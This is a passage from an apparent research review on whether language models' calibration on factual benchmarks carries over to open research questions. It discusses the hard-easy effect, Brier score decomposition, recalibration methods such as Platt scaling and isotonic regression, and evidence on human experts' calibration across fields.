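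The reply refutes the strongest version of the argument from missing answers, which holds that a model's confidence about an open question can only be a report of opinion. But it doesn't show that the signal means the same thing on open questions as it does on trivia. Agreement between repeated attempts is a good sign on trivia because attempts that come from real knowledge tend to agree. On an open question, attempts may agree because the literature is one-sided, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

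### Harder questions, more overconfidence

If a general signal worked perfectly, confidence would fall as fast as accuracy when questions got harder. Michael and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Across all question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, a strong pattern that psychologists have long observed in people and call the hard-easy effect. The results for three of the models follow, with accuracy first and mean confidence second.

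| Question set | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School reading comprehension (SAT) | 93% / 79% | 99% / 83% | 99% / 93% |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 97% / 92% | 97% / 92% | 98% / 95% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85% / 93% | 84% / 92% | 85% / 99% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 36% / 86% | 45% / 71% | 97% / 98% |

Difficulty here depends on the model. The logic puzzles were easy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its confidence in them was about right.

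These sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a set in which little besides difficulty varies. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability. The models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year range, where it was 92.0%.

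A regression of overconfidence on difficulty shows how well each model adjusted its confidence. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell as fast as accuracy, and a slope of 1 means that it didn't fall at all. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models, with Claude Haiku 3 at almost exactly 1. Some of the reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers, and that model's slope was still only 0.18.

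Noise alone can explain the pattern. If confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a shift in the same direction in a different set of models. It compared accuracy with the chance of success implied by how much effort a task seemed to need. For all 12 models, the implied chance of success was higher relative to accuracy on the hard tasks than on the standard ones.

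### Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA

The best-known results on hard questions come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote at the frontier of their subjects. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam, the models tested at launch had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%. The leaderboard measures calibration by root-mean-square error, which squares the gap in each confidence band before averaging and so gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does.

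Calibration errors have fallen since then. Han, Lee and colleagues (April 2025) asked in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* whether the lower errors of two new models meant that they were better calibrated. They might not, because the error also falls when a model gets more answers right. For example, a model that always claims 100% confidence has an error of 100 minus its accuracy. The last column below gives that figure for comparison, next to results for *Humanity's Last Exam* from May 2026.

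| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |

Gemini's calibration error is much lower than the errors at launch, but barely lower than it would be if the model always claimed to be certain. The same is true of the most accurate model on the leaderboard in autumn 2026, which has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. Constant certainty would give it an error of 45. The runner-up is a real improvement, with an error of only 20 at an accuracy of 46.5%, practically the same as Gemini's.

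Two features of the exam make models look worse than they would on an ordinary set of hard questions. The first is that contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple-choice. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence, and someone keeps only the 20 it gets wrong. On those 20, it is 80% confident and never right. The selection did not use newer models, but they probably share some of the older models' mistakes.

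Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because they cause confident, correct answers to be marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam and retested Gemini 3 Pro. The model's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on the full set, and from 74 to 45 on the revised questions alone, where its accuracy rose from 19% to 49%.

GPT-5's calibration error on SimpleQA was only about 10 points in the results from Wu and colleagues, although that set is also meant to be hard for models. The related GPT-5 Pro had an error of 49 points in the February 2026 results from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The model versions and error measures differ, but probably not by enough to explain a fivefold gap.

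### How much difficulty explains

If difficulty alone explained how overconfidence changes between sets of questions, a researcher could estimate a model's accuracy in a new field and correct its confidence accordingly. The LifeEval slopes allow a rough test. Between science trivia and logic puzzles, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 61 points. Its LifeEval slope of 0.60 predicts that its overconfidence should rise by 37 points, but it rose by 54. For Claude Sonnet 4, the predicted rise is 17 points and the actual rise was 31. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predicted rise is 10 points and the actual rise was 44. On this estimate, difficulty accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the change.

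These shares are very approximate, because there were only 86 logic puzzles and the relationship may not be linear. A likely reason for the shortfall is that the difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from its wording. Anyone can see that guessing an age at death to within one year is harder than to within twenty. The wording of a logic puzzle doesn't show how hard it is, and the same is true of many research questions.

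Calibration can also differ greatly between sets of nearly equal difficulty. On LifeEval, Claude Sonnet 4 had an accuracy of 54% and a mean confidence of 50%. In another test, Michael and colleagues showed it ready-made answers, presented as its own. Its mean confidence in them was 96%, though only 52% were right. This depends on the model as well as the task, since the mean confidence of OpenAI's o3 was within 2 points of the share of right answers on both sets. The subject can matter too. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) found persistent miscalibration on questions about people.

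Questions about the future of science add another source of error. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 had an ECE of only 0.033 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. When models judged whether future advances were feasible, all of them, including GPT-5.4, had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 tended to answer yes, while most others tended to answer no. Difficulty alone can't explain why models lean in opposite directions on the same questions.

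The hard-easy effect is a reason to expect overconfidence on an open research question if the question is harder than the ones the model was tested on. We can't use it to work out how much to lower the model's stated confidence, because that depends on the model's accuracy on such questions, which nobody knows.

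## The view that only part of it carries over

The third, intermediate view distinguishes a model's ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones from its ability to set that confidence at the right numerical level. Either ability may carry over to a new field without the other.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, the ranking of the model's forecasts held up better than their overall level. The model solved far fewer conjectures than it forecast, but its forecasts still tended to rank the solved ones above the unsolved ones (AUROC 0.714). In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found the reverse when they tested trained models on a field of biology left out of their training. More than half of the improvement in level carried over, but almost none of the improvement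 in ranking did.

On questions with known answers, too, a model can rank its answers well by confidence but be poorly calibrated. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured token-probability confidence in 14 chat models, now old, on five multiple-choice sets. More accurate models had higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83), from 52% for the weakest model to 86% for the strongest. Calibration error was not significantly correlated with accuracy (−0.21), though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chat distorts a model's information about its own uncertainty but does not erase it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found good ranking and high calibration error (ECE) in newer open models.

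The link between accuracy and ranking gives some reason to doubt the intermediate view. If a model can rank its answers well only in subjects where it is fairly accurate, its ranking may fail in a new field along with its accuracy. But the link comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model changes fields.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, split the Brier score into three terms that keep these effects apart. Group the answers by confidence, so that nₖ of the n answers have confidence pₖ. Let oₖ be the share of right answers in that group and o the share overall. Then

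Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (oₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Reliability is the calibration part of the score and, despite its name, measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. Foster and Hart's refinement part equals uncertainty minus resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to proper scoring rules in general.

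Each term can change separately in a new field. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, reliability gets worse if the model's overall confidence no longer matches its accuracy, and resolution falls if its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Resolution differs slightly from ranking because it ignores whether higher confidence goes with the right answers. A model that was right more often at 0.2 confidence than at 0.8 could have high resolution, but its AUROC would be below 0.5.

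### Repairing the level

Suppose a model answers questions in a new field. It states a confidence of 0.9 on half of them and gets 30% of those right, and it states 0.6 on the other half and gets 10% right. The model is far too confident, but the answers it is more confident in are right more often. Once enough of the questions have resolved, a scientist can relabel every 0.9 as 0.3 and every 0.6 as 0.1.

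| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.305 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.455 |
| Relabelled: 0.3 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Always the base rate: 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the three terms can be calculated from scores like these. Reliability is how much relabelling improves the score (0.455 − 0.15), resolution is how much better the relabelled forecast scores than the base rate (0.16 − 0.15), and uncertainty is the base rate's score.

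Nearly all of the gain comes from lowering the stated probabilities overall, and always saying 0.2 would have achieved most of it. The ranking adds only 0.01, but it would still help a scientist who has time to follow up half of the answers. Of the answers marked 0.9, 30% are right, compared with 20% of answers chosen at random. When few answers are right, a useful ranking can improve the Brier score very little.

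Two standard methods do this relabelling when confidence takes many values. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, passes the confidence s through an S-shaped curve:

repaired probability = 1 / (1 + exp(A·s + B))

Logistic regression chooses A and B to fit the known outcomes. In the example, A ≈ −4.5 and B ≈ 4.9 turn 0.9 into 0.3 and 0.6 into 0.1. The same curve would turn 0.75 into 0.18, although none of the model's confidence levels was 0.75. Platt scaling can work with little data because it fits only two numbers, but the result is wrong if the true relationship has a different shape.

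One such case resembles a change of field. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) considers models trained on data with most of the negative cases removed, which raises the base rate of positive cases. It proves that Platt scaling can't properly calibrate even a perfect model trained this way, though it generally still helps. If only the base rate differs, the exact correction is to add a constant to the model's log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is its predicted probability. Platt scaling can do this if its input is the log-odds instead of s.

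Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher confidence should never map to a lower probability. It starts with the share of right answers at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels whose shares are in the wrong order. For example, if equal numbers of answers at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are right 10%, 30% and 20% of the time, confidences of 0.7 and 0.8 both become 0.25. The method can fit any rising curve, but it can also fit chance fluctuations in a small sample.

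### How many resolved questions the repair needs

In the example, with ten resolved questions, five from each half, relabelling each half with its observed share of right answers lowers the expected Brier score on new questions from 0.455 to 0.18. Using the same ten questions to estimate a single base rate does slightly better, at 0.175. Relabelling each half is ahead with 30 questions (0.160 against 0.165) and further ahead with 100 (0.153 against 0.162). A handful of outcomes can therefore correct gross overconfidence, but it takes a few dozen to benefit from a ranking this weak.

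The scientist also has to score the repair on questions that weren't used to fit it. On the ten questions used for fitting, the expected score would be 0.12, much better than the 0.18 on new ones. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* notes more generally that decomposing a score on an existing sample overestimates what recalibration could achieve.

In a test on real models, about 100 graded answers were enough to remove most of the calibration error in a new subject area. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate model to read a question and another model's answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. On subject areas left out of its training, the small model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.271. Platt scaling fitted to the graded answers from the new area cut this to 0.050, and isotonic regression cut it to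 0.080. On answers from four unfamiliar models, isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling (0.058 against 0.076).

Other evidence on small samples is also divided. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) cites earlier work that supports Platt scaling when data are limited. In *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), isotonic regression performed better with only tens of labelled examples and very few positives.

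Some decisions need even less data. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which a model should decline to answer. This substantially improved the models' scores under scoring that deducted one or two points for each wrong answer. A threshold only requires confidence scores that rank answers usefully, even if they are not accurate probabilities.

### No ranking, no repair

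If a model's stated confidence is 0.9 for every answer, recalibration can at best replace 0.9 with the base rate. Isotonic regression gives the same result for a model whose confidence is consistently higher when it is wrong, because the method merges all the confidence levels into one. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that, as a general rule for weather forecasts, statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but can't improve resolution.

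Recalibrating stated confidence may do little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, as Hayes and colleagues' results show. Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.299 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.326 to 0.232, but AUROC stayed at 0.610. About 53% of the answers were correct, so stating 53% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.249. Most of the improvement again came from matching the base rate. Isotonic regression raised AUROC slightly, to 0.644, but it adds no new information about individual answers. AUROC can rise because the method gives some wrongly ordered pairs of answers the same confidence, and ties earn half credit.

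The separate model did have new information, because its input included the answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.863. But it was trained on more than 32,000 graded answers, and its discrimination was lower on subject areas left out of training. A hundred graded answers were enough to correct its calibration in those areas, but they did not restore its discrimination.

A low ECE after recalibration is therefore no evidence that a model understands its own reliability in the new field. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) demonstrates this with models trained to interpret other models' internal activity. After recalibration, nearly every method of measuring their confidence had a low ECE, including some that had assigned higher confidence to wrong answers than to correct ones. The paper concludes that once labels are available, AUROC rather than ECE distinguishes the methods.

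Recalibration can discard useful information in a model's confidence estimates. In *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), two traditional methods applied to Llama models calling software tools produced estimates close to the base rate. These estimates had low calibration error but were of little use for making decisions.

### What this means for open questions

If ranking carries over to alignment research, a modest set of resolved questions from that field would make a model's confidence usable on similar questions. A scientist would fit a curve to the resolved questions, check it on further outcomes, and then might read a stated 0.9 as 0.3. If only the level carries over, the model's probabilities are right on average but don't show which answers are more likely to be correct. The model might give every proposed training method a 20% chance of working, and about 20% of them would work. That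 would help with planning a budget but not with choosing a method.

This affects which model a scientist should prefer. On SimpleQA, Finlay and colleagues found that a rival training scheme had a lower ECE than CALIBER but a lower AUROC. If the scientist will eventually learn the outcomes, the higher AUROC matters more, because they can use those outcomes to correct the model's overall confidence level. Without outcomes they can't make that correction, so a lower ECE on other questions matters more, provided there is some reason to expect it to carry over.

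A recalibration curve can't be fitted to questions that never resolve, because they have no outcomes. A scientist could borrow a curve from resolved questions in the same field, but a curve that works for a whole set of questions may fail for part of it. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 over a whole set of Portuguese requests and 0.312 on those about dates and times. ECE is biased upward in small groups, which explains some of that gap but probably not most of it. Research questions that resolve quickly are also likely to be those with a cheap and decisive experiment, so they may not represent the rest.

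A scientist can use the ranking without first correcting the confidence values, by starting with the highest-confidence answer. But without known outcomes, nobody can tell whether this order is better than a random one.

### What the three views predict

The intermediate view needs to be specific about which part carries over, because otherwise any mixed result would confirm it. The table uses the version in which ranking carries over but the level doesn't, so a result like the one in biology counts against it. The view that calibration belongs to a set of questions is hard to refute with a single result, because it allows good calibration in a new field by luck. It would be less plausible if models that did well on factual questions also did well in one new field after another.

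| Test | Calibration is a general ability | Calibration holds only for a set of questions | Only the ranking carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts in different fields | People calibrated in one field are calibrated in others | Calibration in one field is no guide to another | People have more confidence in their better judgments, but the numbers are off |
| Stated, sampled and token-probability confidence | A reading that is calibrated on trivia stays calibrated | The best reading changes with the questions | Each reading keeps its ranking but needs a new curve |
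| Separate claims in a long text | Confidence fits as well as it does for short answers | Results on short answers are no guide | False claims get lower confidence, but not low enough |
| Proofs and open conjectures | The forecast success rate matches the actual one | Calibration varies with the type of problem | Solved problems get higher forecasts, but the expected total is wrong |
| Evidence against popular opinion | Confidence follows the evidence | Confidence follows opinion wherever the training text has no answers | Better-supported claims rank higher, but popularity distorts the level |
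| Quality of research | Probabilities match later outcomes | Success depends on the field and the measure of quality | Better work ranks higher, but the probabilities are wrong |

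## How far human experts' calibration carries over between fields

Psychologists and meteorologists measured people's calibration decades before anyone measured a language model's. Their research covers fields where outcomes soon become known, such as weather and medicine. It also covers the measurement of physical constants, which closely resembles open research. Most studies cover one group of people in one field, and only a few test whether the same people stay calibrated when the questions change.

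### Calibration in five fields

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the early research in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976) and found that weather forecasters were well calibrated and most other people were not. The best-known data come from Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who in 1977 published results for about 25,000 forecasts of rain in Chicago. Across most of the probability scale, rain followed about as often as the forecasters said it would. These forecasters had years of practice on a single type of question and always got the answer within a day or so.

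Physicians were much worse calibrated when estimating the probability of pneumonia. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted 2009), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead had nine physicians at an outpatient clinic estimate this probability for about 1,500 patients with a cough. Only about one in five of the patients given a probability of 80% to 90% had the disease. But the physicians responded to differences in how informative the symptoms were, so their estimates contained useful information despite being poorly calibrated.

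Overestimating the probability of pneumonia may do less harm than it seems. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski reports that most physicians acted as though a patient had pneumonia once their estimate passed a certain threshold, and that this threshold varied greatly between physicians. A physician whose estimates are too high can still treat patients sensibly by using a high threshold, but a colleague who took the same estimates at face value would overtreat.

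In bridge, a card game, one side commits to winning a certain number of tricks. In 1987 Gideon Keren asked players to estimate the chance that the side would succeed. Expert tournament players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Amateurs also learn the result of every hand within minutes, so prompt feedback was not enough to make them calibrated.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) has the most direct comparison of experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialties. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They were overconfident, and in a sense their poor calibration carried over between fields, since they were no better calibrated inside their own specialty than outside it. They were also no better within their specialty at distinguishing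 events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

Physics is the closest of the five fields to open research. A physicist who publishes a measurement with an error bar is in effect stating how likely the true value is to fall within a certain range. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined the history of such measurements and found that physicists consistently underestimated their errors. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% were outside their 98% ranges, when only 2% should have been. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside the range was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%.

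Repeating an experiment shows how much its results vary by chance, but it doesn't reveal an error that affects every repetition in the same way. Physicists have to judge how large such an error might be, and many of them can misjudge it in the same way. For example, measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one accepted today.

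Other experts make similar errors. Shlyakhter (1994) analysed past errors in population projections, energy projections and physical measurements, and proposed using them to widen the uncertainty ranges on new estimates. Particle physicists use a blunter correction, the "five sigma" rule, under which they take a discovery seriously only if the chance of seeing such a result without new physics is below about one in 3.5 million. Both corrections require a long record of similar questions with known outcomes.

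### Regular environments and prompt feedback

In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of firefighters and other professionals, proposed two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's own confidence is not good evidence that these conditions hold.

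Rain forecasting and bridge offer both regular patterns and prompt feedback. Pneumonia has fairly regular signs, but a physician who sends a patient home without an X-ray may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. Physics is extremely regular, but it can take decades for a better measurement to expose an error. Long-range political forecasting offers little regularity or prompt feedback.

Kahneman and Klein were mainly concerned with accuracy rather than calibration, and a forecaster can be calibrated even in an irregular environment by always stating the base rate. But their two conditions, regular cues and feedback, correspond roughly to two parts of confidence that may carry over separately. Forecasters need regular cues to tell better answers from worse ones, and even those who rank answers well need feedback to learn that their probabilities are too high.

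*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows mathematically why feedback matters even to perfectly rational forecasters. If they learn each outcome before making the next forecast, they should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

For example, suppose a forecaster considers 50 safety methods that work on current AI systems and asks of each whether it will work on more capable ones. The forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the new systems will resemble the old. If they do, each method has a 90% chance of working, and if they don't, each has a 30% chance. The right probability for every method is then

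0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.6

But the forecaster should expect about 45 successes or about 15, and almost certainly not the 30 that calibration would require. If the outcomes arrived one at a time, the forecaster could tell from the first few which case applied and move later forecasts towards 90% or 30%. If they arrived all at once, a reasonable forecaster would look badly miscalibrated. Open questions in a young field often depend on a few shared assumptions, so even a set of questions that had all been resolved could be a poor test of the person or model that had judged them.

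### Training people to be calibrated

Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had already tried such training in *Training for calibration* (1980). They gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, with detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. People's calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with three sessions, showed the same pattern. The two experiments trained only 24 people in total.

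Such fast learning suggests that people mainly learned to state less extreme probabilities, rather than to judge each answer better. That habit helps on tasks where they are overconfident but can hurt where they are underconfident, as they are likely to be on easy questions because of the hard-easy effect. Training on varied tasks may help calibration transfer. In 1958 Adams and Adams trained people on several tasks and found moderate transfer, and Steyvers and colleagues later found some transfer after training a language model on several subjects at once.

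Stone and Opel (2000) asked people to judge slides of artworks and gave them either feedback on their own performance or teaching about art. The feedback improved their calibration but not their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell good answers from bad ones, while the teaching improved their discrimination but not their calibration. So a course in calibration may correct people's level of confidence in a new field, but they probably need knowledge of the field itself to tell which answers are good.

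Training on one task can slightly improve real forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested short training sessions with 153 business students, who then made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks (*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*). The more challenging version took under half an hour and modestly reduced overconfidence. However, forecasting football is more like forecasting the weather than forecasting research outcomes, because the results arrive every week.

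Even within one profession, more experience may improve calibration on one task but not another. When 56 paediatricians at different stages of training predicted test results, the more experienced ones were better calibrated on chest X-rays. On throat cultures, calibration did not improve consistently with experience, although similar shares of the results were positive (33% for throat cultures and 29% for X-rays).

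### Cooke's classical model

Governments often need estimates that no existing data can provide. In *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* (2014), for instance, Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues asked experts about the establishment of two invasive carp species in Lake Erie. They combined the answers using the "classical model", a method Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. This method is the nearest human equivalent of using performance on factual questions to justify trust in answers to open ones.

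Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are ones that existing data can't settle. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers or soon will, but the experts don't. The analyst weights each expert's answers to the target questions by how well that expert did on the calibration questions.

For every quantity, the expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The true value should then be below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time. Write pᵢ for these expected shares and sᵢ for the shares observed over N questions. The gap between them is

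I = Σᵢ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and the calibration score is

P(χ²₃ ≥ 2 · N · I)

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance, so higher is better. Three hypothetical experts who each answer ten questions might score as follows.

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
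|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so a second score, called information, is higher when experts concentrate their probability on a narrow range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than ten. Expert C would need an information score about 460 times expert A's to get the same weight.

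Experts commonly differ widely in calibration, and expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee calibration in it. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 professional studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions from their own fields. About three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, which is low enough to reject the hypothesis that they were calibrated.

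### Do the weights work on new questions?

Analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so they test the method by cross-validation. They calculate the weights from some of the calibration questions and score the combined forecast on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights and averaging the results over every possible choice of those questions. The weighted forecast had a higher combined score than a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. Its score was typically 1.4 times as high, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. In the larger collection of 49 studies, the weighted forecast did better in 42.

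The weighted forecasts had the advantage because their ranges were narrower, not because they were better calibrated. In the larger collection, their mean calibration score on new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the simple averages. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is bad. But a study with ten calibration questions leaves only two for each test, and two questions can hardly reveal miscalibration.

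Cooke and colleagues therefore also tested whether differences between experts are just luck. For each question, they shuffled the answers among the members of a panel, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel should look like a typical shuffled one. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such cases. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. These results are good evidence that calibration is a lasting property of a person, at least across about a dozen questions from one field.

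Cooke co-wrote most of these favourable evaluations, and other researchers have been less convinced. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) removed one question at a time from 14 studies and found that performance weights did better on the missing question in nine of the studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

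Cooke replied that removing one question biases the test against his method. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and a coin then lands heads five times and tails five times. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast for the missing tail falls to 0.32. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way, so every removal makes the missing result look less likely. Cooke (2008) instead split 13 larger sets of questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

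A small set of questions can still give unstable weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, leaving out three questions at a time changed the weights so much that seven experts had a weight of 1 in some versions and 0 in others. In a study of San Diego, the weighted forecast did worse than the simple average no matter how many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights. They found no feature of a study's design, such as the number of experts or questions, that predicted where the method would work. The method tended to do better when the panel's best expert was well calibrated.

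Bolger and Rowe (2015) raise a more basic objection in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to help much because it is hard to construct a valid measure of expertise. Cooke (2015), in a reply under the same title, points out that they didn't use the large public record of expert performance. But that record consists of answers to calibration questions, so it can't show whether those questions resemble the target questions closely enough. In the carp study, cross-validation can show that some experts were better at estimating quantities that someone had already measured. Concluding that they were also better at predicting an invasion that hadn't happened requires a further assumption.

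### What carries over to language models

The evidence from human experts gives little support for judging a model's confidence on research questions by its calibration on trivia. Even Cooke's method, which is designed for questions without known answers, relies on calibration questions from the experts' own field. Choosing those questions takes considerable work. In the ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set took longer than producing the questions. An equivalent test for alignment research would use experimental results that researchers had obtained but not yet published.

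Calibration may carry over more widely in models than in people. A weather forecaster gets feedback on a few kinds of question, while a model trains on text about nearly every subject, so fewer questions are entirely unlike its training. The results partly support this. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved only modestly on related tasks, whereas in the experiments by Finlay and colleagues, training on mathematics removed most of a model's calibration error on difficult science questions. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison.

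Models have less of an advantage in the kind of feedback they get. Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning tells them whether an answer to an open question is right, and their weights usually stay fixed after release. A Chicago forecaster could notice in spring that the winter's forecasts had been too high and adjust, but a model can do this only if someone retrains it or puts the outcomes in its prompt.

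With a panel of experts, the classical model can also give an overconfident member no weight, because the others have different training and make different mistakes. Repeated answers from one language model don't offer this protection, since they come from the same training and are likely to share the same errors. Separate models may not be much better if they learned from the same text, since even separate laboratories once agreed on the wrong speed of light.

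## Three ways to read a model's confidence, and where they disagree

We can measure a language model's confidence in three ways, using the confidence stated in its answer, how often it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly, or the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. Calibration on trivia may carry over to open questions for one of these measures but not for another.

### What each reading measures

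Models state confidence in words such as "likely", which they learned from people and use much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 such expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them slightly higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people.

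So models can interpret "unlikely" roughly as a person means it, but they don't necessarily use the word for answers that are unlikely to be right. Stephanie Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Many small models aren't calibrated even by imitation. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

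Sampled confidence measures how repeatable an answer is, and this depends partly on the user's settings. A model computes a score x for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

The user chooses the temperature, T. Suppose two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. The first answer's probability is 0.55 at T = 2, 0.69 at T = 0.5 and 0.98 at T = 0.1. Another common setting keeps only the most likely tokens, using the fewest whose total probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first answer is left, so all the samples agree.

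In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that any degree of confidence a model has should come from its weights, not from a user's sampling settings. They accept that sampling at T = 1 with no tokens discarded avoids the distortion those settings can cause, but they see no established reason why the frequencies of the answers should then match a degree of confidence.

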